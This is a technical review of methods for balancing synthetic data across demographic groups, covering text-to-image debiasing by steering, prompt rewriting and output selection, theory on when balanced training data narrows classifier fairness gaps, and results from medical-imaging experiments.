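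In the main experiment, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated images of 100 people in each of six occupations, and the researchers repeated this five times. Steering reduced the imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 for sex and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race, according to a classifier that was not used for steering. The images matched their prompts about as well as before. FID, which measures statistical distance from real images, improved from 259 to about 227. But the real images came from FairFace, a racially balanced collection, so a better mix of faces could explain some of the improvement. The main drawback is that each image took 37.3 seconds instead of 3.2. It also needed nearly three times the memory.

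### Rewriting the prompt

A user who can't access the embedding can still edit the prompt. FairT2I automates this with a language model that lists attributes the prompt doesn't specify, along with possible values for each. For each image, software then draws a value at random and adds it to the prompt, giving for example "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". The list can include non-human attributes such as time or colour, so the method also works for prompts about houses or cars.

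Sakurai and Sato also describe a non-uniform draw that starts from employment statistics and gives a group with real-world share $r$ a probability proportional to $r^{1/T}$. For an occupation that is 90% men, $T = 1$ reproduces the 90:10 split, $T = 2$ gives 75:25, and very large values of $T$ approach 50:50.

They tested the uniform version on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Twenty people rated grids of nine images from 1 to 5, and these are the average ratings for occupations:

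| Prompts | Image quality | Faithfulness to the original prompt | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.97 | 4.08 | 2.79 |
| Rewritten with lists from GPT-4o | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| Rewritten with lists from DeepSeek-V3 | 4.04 | 3.93 | 3.75 |

Diversity rose by about a point, while faithfulness fell by 0.15 to 0.29. In a separate automatic comparison, the share of CEO pictures that most resembled white men fell from 86% to 24% with GPT-4o's lists.

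The results depend on what the language model puts in the list. DeepSeek-V3 listed "female" as the only gender for 14 of 131 occupations and "male" as the only gender for another 21. At least 94% of the pictures of nurses resembled women both before and after rewriting with DeepSeek-V3's lists, although their apparent ethnicity changed. With GPT-4o's lists, at least 45% resembled men. DeepSeek-V3's result for nurses looks more like a failure to correct than the overcorrection Sakurai and Sato suggest, because the share of women hardly changed.

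### Why naming a group can miss the target

Rewriting a prompt helps only if the generator follows the new version. Jiang and colleagues tested this on three image models that anyone can download: Flux-2-dev, Qwen-Image-2512 and HiDream-O1-Image. They asked for headshots of people working in medicine, then used GPT-5.5 to assign each picture to one of 16 combinations of two sexes, two age bands and four racial categories.

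With a neutral prompt, 1,000 images from HiDream covered only three of the 16 combinations, all young women. Another prompt, which listed the categories and told the model to choose one at random with equal probability, produced five combinations, again all women. An image generator draws each picture without a record of the others, so under this instruction the choice still depends on the same skewed network. When software made the random choice and named the result in the prompt, all 16 combinations appeared and 97.4% of the images matched the request.

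The remaining misses weren't spread evenly. GPT-5.5 classified 12.7% of HiDream's "Hispanic/Latino" images as Asian, 22.4% of Qwen's and 46.9% of Flux's. Some of these may be labelling errors. If a user requested all four racial categories equally often from Flux, and requests for the other three always succeeded, about 37% of the images would count as Asian and at most 13% as Hispanic.

More complicated requests failed more often. Jiang and colleagues asked HiDream for photographs of three adults with a specified mix of sexes, ages and races, and only 21.9% of the images had that mix. In a text example, GPT-5.5 generated fictional patients for testing health chatbots, each meant to have a ZIP code from a given quartile of a US social vulnerability index. About 36% of the ZIP codes were in the right quartile. The model can write any ZIP code, but matching the quartile requires it to recall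 how the index ranks that area.

### Selecting from finished outputs

The remaining option is to generate more samples than needed and keep a balanced subset. This works with any generator, as long as someone can label the outputs and every desired group appears at least occasionally.

The classic method, rejection sampling, accepts each output with a probability proportional to $q_i/p_i$, where $p_i$ is group $i$'s share of the generator's output and $q_i$ is its target share. If group A makes up 90% of the output and B makes up 10%, an even target means accepting every B and one A in nine. On average, one output in five is accepted, so 100 accepted outputs take 500 queries. This method requires knowing the generator's shares, and users of a commercial service usually don't know them.

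Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem with an algorithm called the random demand coupon collector. (The coupon collector's problem asks how many packets someone must buy to complete a set of cards.) It has four steps:

1. Before generating anything, draw a group at random for each of the $m$ places, using the target shares. For 100 places and an even target, the list might contain 47 As and 53 Bs.
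2. Generate outputs and label them.
3. Stop when there are enough outputs from each group to fill the list.
4. Fill each place with a randomly chosen output from the right group, and discard the rest.

The list is complete before the generator produces anything, so a skewed generator can only make the wait longer. The groups in the returned set therefore follow the target distribution exactly, whatever proportions the generator produces. Choosing at random within each group also preserves the generator's variety within that group.

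A simpler rule would keep the first 50 outputs from each group. That is fine for a slide deck, but it can distort statistics about pairs or larger sets of people. Jiang and colleagues give the example of testing how often face recognition software mistakes two people for one. They selected sets of 50 faces across the 16 attribute combinations. In a set with nearly equal quotas, 54 of the 1,225 possible pairs (4.4%) come from the same combination, compared with an expected 6.25% in independent random draws. The software confused HiDream's faces much more often within a combination than across combinations, so the quotas gave a false-match rate of 4.7%, whereas random draws from the target population would give 6.4%. A version of the coupon collector with a limit of 200 queries gave 6.1%.

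### What a rare group costs

Suppose a group should fill half of 100 places. If it appears in 10% of outputs, each query yields a tenth of a usable image on average, so filling 50 places takes about 500 queries. At 1%, it takes about 5,000. Jiang and colleagues prove that no exact selection method can need fewer queries on average than

$$\max_i \frac{m\,q_i}{p_i}$$

even if it knows the generator's shares. The coupon collector stays close to this limit when it returns many outputs. In the 10% case, not knowing the shares therefore costs almost nothing.

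The number of queries varies from run to run. In the 10% case, about two runs in three would take between 415 and 585 queries. Even a balanced generator needs extra queries, because its random output won't exactly match the random list. Filling 100 places from a 50:50 generator would take about 111 queries. Jiang and colleagues prove that any method with a maximum number of queries fails to match the target distribution exactly for almost every set of generator shares.

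### Settling for an approximate match

The approximate version can stop before it has filled the original list. After each query, it calculates $\alpha$, the probability that the outputs collected so far could fill a new random list. If it stops early, it draws a list from those it can fill and returns the matching outputs. The distance from the target, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is then at most $-\ln \alpha$. With 50 Bs and plenty of As, the collection could fill 54% of random lists of 100 places, so the bound is 0.62. With 58 Bs, it could fill 96%, and the bound is 0.05. The user sets either the distance at which to stop or a maximum number of queries.

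In a simulation with eight groups, some as rare as 3%, this version used about two queries per returned output, while exact selection needs nearly five in the long run. The KL divergence was below 0.05 per output, a loose standard that would allow a split of about 66:34 between two groups with an even target. Much of the reduction in queries comes from returning fewer members of the rare groups. An alternative that first estimates each group's share of the generator's output and then uses rejection sampling needed more than four queries per output even at its loosest setting, and 28 to 242 at its strictest.

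Jiang and colleagues applied a much stricter standard to the image models. They used selection together with prompts that each named a randomly chosen combination of attributes, and returned 50 headshots at a time. The KL divergence fell below 0.00015 per image, equivalent to a split of about 51:49 between two groups. This took 5.1 queries per returned image for Flux and about 3.1 for Qwen and HiDream. HiDream needed that many even though it followed 97.4% of its prompts, because each of the 16 combinations has only about three places in a batch and the algorithm often has to keep querying to fill the last one.

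For the photographs of three people, the target was an even spread over eight mixes. Many of HiDream's images showed one of the eight mixes, but not the one requested. Selection could still use these images, which raised the usable share from 21.9% to 62.4%. Even so, a close match took nearly 12 queries per returned photograph.

For the invented patients, prompts that named randomly chosen counties worked better than prompts that named a quartile of the vulnerability index and left the model to work out which places fit. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the quartile with a county and didn't mention the index, exact selection took 1.7 queries per returned patient instead of 21.4. The results were also more varied, with the five most common cities accounting for 15% of returned patients instead of 42%.

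Selecting images can't add variety that the generator lacks. In the face recognition test, the software matched 94.7% of pairs of HiDream headshots with the same combination of attributes as the same person, compared with 83.0% for Qwen and 3.7% for Flux. So a set of fifty HiDream headshots can be balanced across all 16 combinations and still contain little more than one recognisable face for each.

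### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost per image kept | Image quality | Faithfulness to the prompt | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draws from a conditional model | One generation | As good as the model is for that group | Depends on how well the model learned the condition | The requested group, if the user sets it |
| Steering the text embedding | Nearly 12 times the usual computing time | Similar in automatic tests | Similar in automatic tests | Only the finished image |
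| Rewriting the prompt | One generation, plus a language model's list | Unchanged in human ratings | Slightly lower in human ratings | The new wording, if the service shows it |
| Selecting from finished outputs | About 5 generations for a group at 10%, or 50 at 1%, if it should fill half the places | Unchanged | Unchanged | The kept images, but not the discarded ones |

For someone running a model on their own computer, whether steering or selection is faster depends on how rare the group is. At the speeds Kim, Kim and Baik measured, generating 100 steered images would take about an hour. If the group makes up 20% of the model's normal output, selecting 100 images requires generating 500, which would take 27 minutes, not counting labelling. If the group makes up 2%, it requires generating 5,000, which would take more than four hours. Selection is faster until the group's share drops below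 about 4%.

Whether users know that the output has been balanced depends mainly on who applies the method. People who add "woman" to their own prompts know what they asked for. If a service adds the word without telling them, they may think the model produced a female engineer from their original prompt, and hidden changes of this kind have caused public disputes. Selecting among outputs leaves the prompt unchanged, but a service that does this without telling users also hides how skewed its model is.

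Users who can only change the prompt can combine prompt rewriting with selection. Suppose half of their prompts name the rare group, and the generator produces that group for 80% of those prompts. The group then makes up at least 40% of the output instead of 10%, and collecting 50 images of it for a balanced set of 100 takes at most about 125 queries instead of 500. Selection alone could not have balanced HiDream's headshots, because 13 of the 16 combinations never appeared.

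## When should balanced data make a classifier fairer?

Balancing a training set is worthwhile only if the classifier trained on it treats the groups more equally. Ma and colleagues work out when this happens for two groups and two labels. Their classifier isn't given a patient's group, so it applies the same rule to everyone. It flags a patient whose estimated probability of disease is at least 50%, which means that at least half of patients with similar features are sick.

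A classifier can perform worse for a small group even with unlimited data, because the larger group supplies most of the records and so largely determines which features the classifier treats as signs of disease. Ma and colleagues distinguish two causes, unequal prevalence and unequal group size.

### Unequal prevalence

In the hospital's 1,000 records, half of group A has the disease, compared with a fifth of group B. Suppose 14 patients have similar features and 4 of them are sick. The classifier estimates their risk at 29% and flags none of them. The hospital then equalises prevalence by quadrupling B's positive records from 40 to 160. If all 4 sick patients belong to B, the data now contain 16 sick patients of this kind and 10 healthy ones, so the estimated risk rises to 62% and the classifier flags them all. If all 4 belong to A, the estimate stays at 29% and the classifier still flags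 none of them.

For perfect synthetic records and an ideal classifier, the general formula is

$$\Psi_{\tilde{P}}(x) - \Psi_P(x) = \log\big(1 + (\mathrm{OR} - 1)\,\omega_B(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a patient's features, and $\Psi_P(x)$ is the log-odds of disease in the original data, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The classifier flags a patient when the log-odds are zero or more. $\Psi_{\tilde{P}}(x)$ is the same quantity after prevalence balancing. OR is the ratio of group A's odds of disease to group B's. A's odds are 400/400 = 1 and B's are 40/160 = 0.25, so OR = 4. $\omega_B(x)$ is B's share of the sick patients who have features $x$.

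| B's share of sick patients with these features | Shift in log-odds | Lowest original risk that the classifier now flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 9% (B's share of all positives) | 0.24 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 29% |
| 100% | 1.39 | 20% |

The shift is never negative, so the classifier still flags everyone it flagged before. The shift also varies from patient to patient, so lowering the 50% threshold for everyone would not have the same effect.

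### Unequal group size

Group size can matter even when prevalence is equal. Suppose a finding on an X-ray is equally common in both groups, but 70% of the B patients who have it are sick, compared with 35% of the A patients. If A makes up 80% of the population, 42% of all patients with the finding are sick. Because this is under half, the classifier flags none of them and misses every sick B patient with the finding. If the groups were the same size, 52.5% would be sick. Because this is over half, the classifier would flag everyone with the finding, including the A patients, most of whom are healthy.

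Ma and colleagues prove that enlarging B raises the estimated risk exactly where the same features indicate a higher risk in B than in A. It lowers the estimate where they indicate a lower risk in B, and changes nothing where the risks are equal.

B's low prevalence is a problem for the hospital because it tends to make B's risk lower than A's for the same features. Adding 120 positive and 480 negative records to B would equalise group sizes but not prevalence, so it could make the classifier stricter and widen the gap. In their analysis of full balancing, Ma and colleagues equalise prevalence first and then group size.

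### Conditions for narrowing the gap

Ma and colleagues prove that full balancing, which makes all four group-label cells the same size, narrows the Equal Opportunity gap under certain conditions. Some of these conditions depend only on the record counts. B must have the lower prevalence, neither prevalence may exceed one half, and A must still be the larger group once prevalence is equal. The hospital's data meets these three. The other conditions depend on where patients lie relative to the classifier's decision boundary, which can't be determined from the counts.

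The most important condition is that B must be over-represented among the sick patients just below the boundary. The hospital's original classifier detects 360 of A's 400 positives and 24 of B's 40, a gap of 30 points. Suppose balancing lets it detect 20 more. If 4 of them belong to B, the detection rates become 94% for A and 70% for B, and the gap narrows to 24 points. If only 1 belongs to B, the gap widens to about 32 points. The gap narrows only if B's share of the newly detected patients exceeds 9%, its share of all positives.

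B's detection rate also must not overtake A's. If B had started only 2 points behind, the same gain of 4 patients would have put it 4 points ahead, a larger gap in the other direction.

Balancing also helps only if enough sick patients are close enough to the decision boundary for the shift to move them across it. Equalising prevalence can't help anyone whose original estimated risk is below 20%, since the largest possible shift is 1.39 in log-odds. If B's missed patients have symptoms that the records don't capture, their estimated risks may all be below 20%.

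Once prevalence is equal, balancing group sizes makes the classifier fairer only if the same features indicate a higher risk in B than in A just below the boundary. If the features indicate the same risk in both groups, this step does not help.

The theorem combines these conditions in one bound:

$$\Delta_{EO}^{\text{before}} - \Delta_{EO}^{\text{after}} \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\, c}{\bar{\omega}_A\,\bar{\omega}_B}\; h \;-\; C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

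Here $\kappa$ is how far B's share of the positives just below the boundary exceeds its share of all positives, and $c$ is a lower bound on the density of positives there. The groups' overall shares of the positives are $\bar{\omega}_A$ and $\bar{\omega}_B$ (91% and 9% in the hospital). The total upward shift, $h$, is the sum of the effects of equalising prevalence, group size and the overall numbers of positives and negatives. The last effect is zero for the hospital, because half of A is already positive. The final term accounts for the generator's error, $\varepsilon$.

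Even when every condition holds, some of the gap can remain, because balancing changes how many sick patients each group has in the data but not how their illness presents. If 90% of A's sick patients and 70% of B's show the textbook signs, a classifier that relies on those signs has a 20-point gap however many records it is trained on. Ma and colleagues show that as real data accumulate and the generator improves, the gap approaches this remainder rather than zero.

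### When another variable interferes

*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses causal reasoning to identify when balancing group and label together yields a classifier that ignores the group and stays accurate if the link between group and label changes. This happens if two conditions both hold. First, among people with the same label, the features that really indicate the label do not vary with the group. Second, within each group, the remaining features carry no information about the label or about those indicative features.

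Researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a strip of coloured noise standing in for the sensitive group. The classifier had to tell small digits from large ones, and in the original data the colour nearly determined the label. Balancing colour and label raised worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. When the researchers added a green cross whose position was also linked to the label, balancing on colour alone left worst-group accuracy at 56%. When the colour depended on the label and the group together, worst-group accuracy was 0%.

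A hospital could have the same problem as in the green cross experiment. If it sends its sickest patients to one scanner, the images may carry traces of that scanner, and balancing by sex and diagnosis doesn't remove the link between scanner and disease.

The effect of balancing also depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. A disease causes the signs on an X-ray, but the text of a product review causes readers to rate it as helpful. Schrouff and colleagues show that balancing can discard useful information in the second kind of task. On Amazon reviews with an artificial group marker, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40%, but accuracy on the training distribution was 57%, compared with 66% for a model trained with only the labels balanced.

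### The cost of an imperfect generator

Ma and colleagues measure a generator's error in each cell by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and synthetic distributions give to any set of patients. They weight each cell's error by how much of the final dataset its synthetic records make up. For the hospital,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{360}{1600}\,\varepsilon_{B+} + \frac{240}{1600}\,\varepsilon_{B-}$$

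where $B+$ and $B-$ are B's positives and negatives. The largest weight falls on the cell with only 40 real records, which is also the hardest to model.

The bound is too loose to guarantee that balancing the hospital's data would make the classifier fairer. The definitions in the proof imply that $C$ is at least 11. If perfect synthetic records would narrow the gap by 6 points, the bound guarantees an improvement only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.003%, and a generator trained on 40 patients is very unlikely to be that accurate. Balancing might still work, but the hospital would have to test the classifier on real patients to find out.

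Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) note in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* that without assumptions about the data's structure, the error typically shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/p}$ for $n$ real records with $p$ features. (They measure the error by a different distance.) With 15 features, halving the error would take about 33,000 times as many records. Practical generators can do better only if their assumptions about the structure are right.

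This theory doesn't cover SMOTE, which places new records on the lines between real ones. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, points confined to a finite set of lines can be as far as possible from a continuous distribution in total variation. Their experiments are therefore evidence that SMOTE can work, but the theorem doesn't apply to them. Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) prove separate guarantees for SMOTE in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, but these cover prediction error, not fairness.

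Developers often check synthetic records by confirming that their nearest real neighbours have the intended label. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) points out that this check is circular for SMOTE, because the nearest neighbours are usually the two real records that SMOTE interpolated between. A meaningful check needs real records that the generator did not use, and a hospital with 40 positives can hardly spare them.

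### What happens to risk estimates and accuracy

A classifier trained on balanced data learns the prevalence in those data. Full balancing multiplies the odds of disease in group B by four and leaves the odds in group A unchanged. If the other features reveal who belongs to B, the classifier will estimate a 50% risk for a B patient whose true risk is 20%, and a 31% risk for one whose true risk is 10%. A doctor who reads these estimates as probabilities will overtreat patients in B.

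This kind of miscalibration is common. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* examined logistic regression, a simple model that estimates probabilities from a weighted sum of features. Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE all made it strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE worsened a logistic regression's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, from 0.076 to 0.130. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored about 0.10.

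Accuracy on the real population can fall as well. In the earlier example of 14 similar patients, balancing makes the classifier find 4 sick B patients but also raise 10 false alarms, so it is right about 4 patients instead of 10. The Equal Opportunity gap doesn't count the false alarms. Ma and colleagues prove that, when all four cells count equally, training on fully balanced data gives an error within twice the generator error of the lowest possible, but they don't prove this for the real population.

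If the aim is only to find more cases of a rare disease, balancing may be unnecessary. Ma, Lyu and Zhang show that changing the overall share of positives alters an ideal model's probabilities but not the order in which it ranks patients. Lowering the threshold therefore gives the same decisions without distorting the probabilities, and *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that balancing and lowering the threshold gave similar results. Balancing between groups, however, changes the ranking, because it shifts some patients' scores more than others', as the log-odds formula shows.

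### Choosing where and how much to add

Since equal cells are not necessarily the best mixture, Ma and colleagues propose a search for a better one. They call it Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA):

1. Split the real training data into several parts, or folds, keeping the proportions of the four cells the same in each. In turn, hold out each fold and fit a generator to the rest.
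2. Start with no synthetic records.
3. Try adding synthetic records to one cell at a time, or removing some of those added earlier.
4. For each option, train a classifier on the real and synthetic records, and measure its Equal Opportunity gap and error on the held-out real records.
5. Reject any option whose error exceeds that of the unaugmented classifier by more than a set limit.
6. Of the remaining options, adopt the one with the smallest gap if it improves on the current gap by more than a set minimum, then return to step 3.
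7. If none does, try nearby combinations that change several cells at once, and stop if those fail too.
8. Refit the generator on all the training data, generate the chosen numbers of records and train the final classifier.

They tested this on simulated data with 15 features. The training set had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in B. All the classifiers were logistic regressions. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE that creates more records where the classes are hard to separate. These are averages over 200 runs:

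| Training data | Equal Opportunity gap (points) | Accuracy with equal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.0 | 61.9% |
| Full balancing, reweighting | 23.6 | 73.5% |
| Full balancing, SMOTE | 21.4 | 75.6% |
| Full balancing, ADASYN | 20.6 | 75.8% |
| ACASA, reweighting | 16.7 | 73.1% |
| ACASA, SMOTE | 14.5 | 75.3% |
| ACASA, ADASYN | 15.3 | 75.2% |

Full balancing removed only about a quarter of the gap, as expected if the positives in the two groups have different features. ACASA removed nearly half. Where records were added mattered more than whether they were synthetic. Switching from full balancing to ACASA narrowed the gap by about 7 points with either reweighting or SMOTE, while switching from reweighting to SMOTE narrowed it by about 2 points.

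The accuracy column is biased towards balancing because the test set's cells were equal in size. Half of the test records were positive, compared with a third of the training records, so the large gains over the original data don't show that accuracy would rise in the population that supplied the training data.

In other simulations, Ma and colleagues varied the two imbalances separately. When they kept both groups at 3,000 records and cut B's positives from 1,500 to 30, the original classifier's gap grew at first but then shrank because the classifier began to miss positives in both groups. The gap generally grew when they kept prevalence equal and shrank B from half of the data to 1%. Full balancing with SMOTE or ADASYN reduced this gap substantially, but the results became erratic when very few real B records remained.

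The real data came from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Ma and colleagues predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years from their age, criminal record and type of charge, with men as group A and women as group B. Full balancing narrowed the gap whether done with reweighting, SMOTE or a diffusion model, and ACASA narrowed it further, mostly in its first step. The limit on lost accuracy was 2.5 percentage points. A "positive" here is a person who reoffends, so narrowing the gap by raising the women's rate means flagging more women as likely to reoffend.

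The researchers then set separate thresholds for men and women to keep the gap below a chosen limit. At the same limit, ACASA gave better predictions than full balancing, which sometimes did worse than the original data.

With enough data and a good enough generator, ACASA is guaranteed to select a mixture close to the fairest one that meets the accuracy limit. The hospital doesn't have enough data for this. If the classifier's prediction for one of B's 40 positives changes, the estimated gap moves by about 2.5 points. In the simulations, ACASA needed an improvement of only slightly more than 0.3 points to adopt a new mixture, so with so few patients it could easily adopt one because of chance.

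### What could a generator add to reweighting?

Reweighting can reproduce any of these mixtures. Equalising the hospital's cells means weighting each of B's positives ten times as much as one of A's, and each of B's negatives two and a half times as much as one of A's. This changes each cell's influence without introducing generator error.

Ma, Lyu and Zhang separate two effects of adding synthetic records for a rare class. The class gains influence in training, and the synthetic distribution differs from the real one. The extra influence can improve the ranking of patients if the model is too simple to represent the true ranking, but it brings no lasting benefit if the model is flexible enough. When positives are very rare, nearly all the true probabilities are close to zero, with a sharp rise at the end, and a simple model may fit that shape badly. Balancing makes the shape smoother. Because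 the benefit comes from the change in influence, reweighting should provide it too.

What remains for the generator is to make the classifier less dependent on the particular records it saw. Ma, Lyu and Zhang give a rough formula for the error of a classifier trained on $n$ real and $m$ synthetic records:

$$\text{error} \approx C\sqrt{\frac{K}{n+m}} + C\,\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}$$

$K$ measures the flexibility of the classifier, $C$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}$ is the generator error. Adding 600 records to the hospital's 1,000 would reduce the first term by about 21%, and the generator's error would have to add less than that. The first term is largest for a flexible classifier with little data, such as a deep network trained on a few thousand scans, so a generator can help most there. The total can't fall below the second term. *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024) likewise finds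 that the bias from the generator doesn't shrink as raw data grows, so reducing it requires a better generator.

The formula assumes the synthetic records are independent of the real ones used in training. To satisfy this assumption, the hospital would have to fit the generator to some of its 40 patients and train the classifier on the others. If it used all 40 for both, the synthetic records would contain no independent information about the population, as Ma and colleagues point out.

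Synthetic records can still contain useful assumptions. SMOTE in effect assumes that a patient halfway between two sick patients is also sick. The extra records help where that is true, but elsewhere they teach the classifier from healthy patients labelled as sick. In the simulations, this assumption reduced the gap by about 2 points. A generator pretrained on other hospitals' scans can help more, because its training data may include forms of the disease that none of the 40 patients had.

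Schrouff and colleagues warn that reweighting may underperform with very flexible networks. A network that fits every training record perfectly has no errors left for the weights to magnify. The case for using a generator is therefore stronger for deep networks that classify images than for the logistic regressions in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

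## What have experiments on balanced synthetic data found?

The largest experiments with balanced synthetic data come from medical imaging. In most of them, the gaps between groups shrank but seldom disappeared. The cause is harder to establish, because adding half a million balanced synthetic scans also gives the classifier more training data, and the generator may have learned from images the classifier never saw.

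### Chest X-rays

In the chest X-ray part of their 2023 study, Ktena and colleagues trained a generator and a classifier on 201,055 images from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. They scored the classifier by its average AUC over five conditions and by the difference in AUC between men and women. On 17,723 X-rays from another collection, ChestX-ray14, adding synthetic images raised the average AUC by 5.2% and narrowed the gap between men and women by 44.6%, compared with a classifier pretrained on ordinary photographs. AUC improved less on new images from Stanford, which resembled the training data.

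Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) later used far more synthetic images and tested them more widely. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on about 67,000 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, to create RoentGen-v2. Each training prompt gave the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's conclusions. To build a balanced dataset, they wrote eight prompts from every report, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic categories. Each finding should therefore appear equally often in every group, which equalises prevalence as well as group size.

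The result was not quite balanced. The researchers used attribute classifiers to check every image and discarded 9.4% of the prompts after repeated failures, nearly all because the race classifier's output did not match the prompt. Of the 565,154 images that remained, 17% were meant to show Asian patients, and about 28% were meant to show each of the other three groups. Asian patients had made up under 4% of the real training images.

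The researchers then trained one classifier on real images only, one on synthetic images only, one on a mixture, and one that learned from the synthetic images first and the real ones afterwards (pretraining followed by fine-tuning). They tested all four on more than 137,000 X-rays from five institutions. These are the average AUCs over eight labels:

| Test images | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic pretraining, then real |
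|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH (Maryland) | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing made no difference in Boston or Vietnam, but pretraining helped everywhere and in almost every group of patients. Of the eight combinations of sex and race in the Boston data, only Asian women saw no significant improvement.

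Moroianu and colleagues measured fairness as the gap between the best-served and worst-served subgroups, calculated separately for AUC and underdiagnosis. Underdiagnosis is the share of patients with a visible abnormality whose X-ray the classifier labels "No Finding".

| Subgroups | Test images | AUC gap, real only | AUC gap, pretrained | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, pretrained |
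|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and race | MIMIC-CXR | 0.149 | 0.149 | 26.0 points | 21.0 points |
| Sex and race | CheXpert | 0.051 | 0.038 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Sex and age | MIMIC-CXR | 0.110 | 0.104 | 61.4 | 51.9 |
| Sex and age | CheXpert | 0.114 | 0.085 | 43.4 | 34.6 |
| Sex and age | NIH | 0.210 | 0.168 | 34.9 | 26.9 |
| Sex and age | PadChest | 0.295 | 0.315 | 60.3 | 49.0 |

The underdiagnosis gap narrowed in all six comparisons, by 19.3% on average, but a gap of 52 points is still very large. The AUC gap across sex and race did not change in Boston, and the gap across sex and age grew in Spain. Most of the changes are uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals before and after pretraining overlap in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions are both for underdiagnosis across sex and age (CheXpert and PadChest).

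A classifier can also have small gaps because it performs only moderately well for every group. The classifier trained only on synthetic images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps across sex and age, but its AUC was lower than the pretrained classifier's at every institution.

Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report much larger effects. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on CheXpert and generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each label. As they raised the synthetic share of the training data from zero to 100%, one classifier's AUC rose from 0.911 to 0.932, the sex gap fell from 0.030 to 0.003, and the race gap fell from 0.062 to 0.010.

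These results should be treated with caution because only about 10% of the synthetic images carried demographic information, so the researchers equalised the diagnoses but had little control over the groups. It is also hard to tell whether the fairness gaps were measured on real or synthetic images, because the AUCs are surprisingly high. The same two types of classifier scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on the three real test collections and up to 0.90 on synthetic test images. If the gaps were measured on synthetic images, they are weak evidence about real patients.

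### Skin, tissue and brain images

Dermatology has produced the most striking improvement and some of the clearest disappointments. Ktena and colleagues used 16,530 cases from a US tele-dermatology service and removed patients of one sex from the training set until at most 1,000 or 100 were left. They mainly measured sensitivity for four high-risk conditions, including melanoma. With at most 100 patients of the rarer sex, a generator conditioned on diagnosis and sex improved sensitivity by 27.3% on similar patients and by 63.5% on an Australian dataset, where it also made the gap between the sexes 7.5 times smaller.

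The Australian result makes the method look better than it would elsewhere, for two reasons. The generator had trained on unlabelled images from the same collection, so the population was partly familiar. The sex that was rare in training was also over-represented in the Australian test set, so any improvement for that group raised the overall score more than it would have elsewhere. With up to 1,000 patients of the rarer sex, Ktena and colleagues noted a minor decline in performance when they added generated images. Training the classifier more often on the real examples of that sex narrowed the gap slightly in every setting.

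The pattern was similar in tissue slides, where the groups were hospitals that stain their samples differently. Synthetic slides narrowed the accuracy gap between hospitals and helped most when two of the three training hospitals had supplied very few labelled slides.

Li and colleagues tested FairGen on smaller datasets: 2,150 skin images grouped by skin tone, 1,234 brain scans from 150 people grouped by age (under 75, or 75 and over), and about 14,000 chest X-rays grouped by sex. Dark skin appeared in 10.6% of the skin images. They trained the same type of classifier with synthetic images from several generators. These are its Equal Opportunity scores, where lower is fairer:

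| Source of synthetic images | Skin | Brain | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.56 | 1.68 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion without balancing | 8.19 | 1.87 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion, full resampling | 6.72 | 2.28 | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion, gentler resampling | 7.29 | 1.88 | 0.37 |
| FairDiffusion | 4.52 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| FairGen | 2.70 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

FairDiffusion is a rival method that adapts the training loss to each demographic group. For both skin images and brain scans, adding ordinary synthetic images made the classifier less fair than adding none. Resampling during the generator's training fixed this problem for skin images but not for brain scans, where full resampling gave the worst score. FairGen had the best score on two of the three datasets, but on chest X-rays it did worse than Stable Diffusion without balancing.

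Li and colleagues report that FairGen improved fairness on skin images by 95.9%, but this figure is an average of four percentage changes and does not mean that the bias almost vanished. Equalized Sensitive Subgroup Performance, a score for which higher is better, rose by 203%, while three measures of disparity fell by 75%, 64% and 42%. Li and colleagues also gave some examples more weight when they trained the final classifier, so part of the gain over the unaugmented classifier may not come from the synthetic images. On three external datasets, FairGen was competitive but did not score best on every measure.

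### Faces and birds

Photographs of faces allow a direct comparison with methods that need no synthetic data. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, compared several generators with Group-DRO, the training method that minimises the loss of the worst-off group. They used three datasets, each with a misleading association:

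- In CelebA, the classifier has to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.
- In Waterbirds, it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and few of the waterbirds appear against land.
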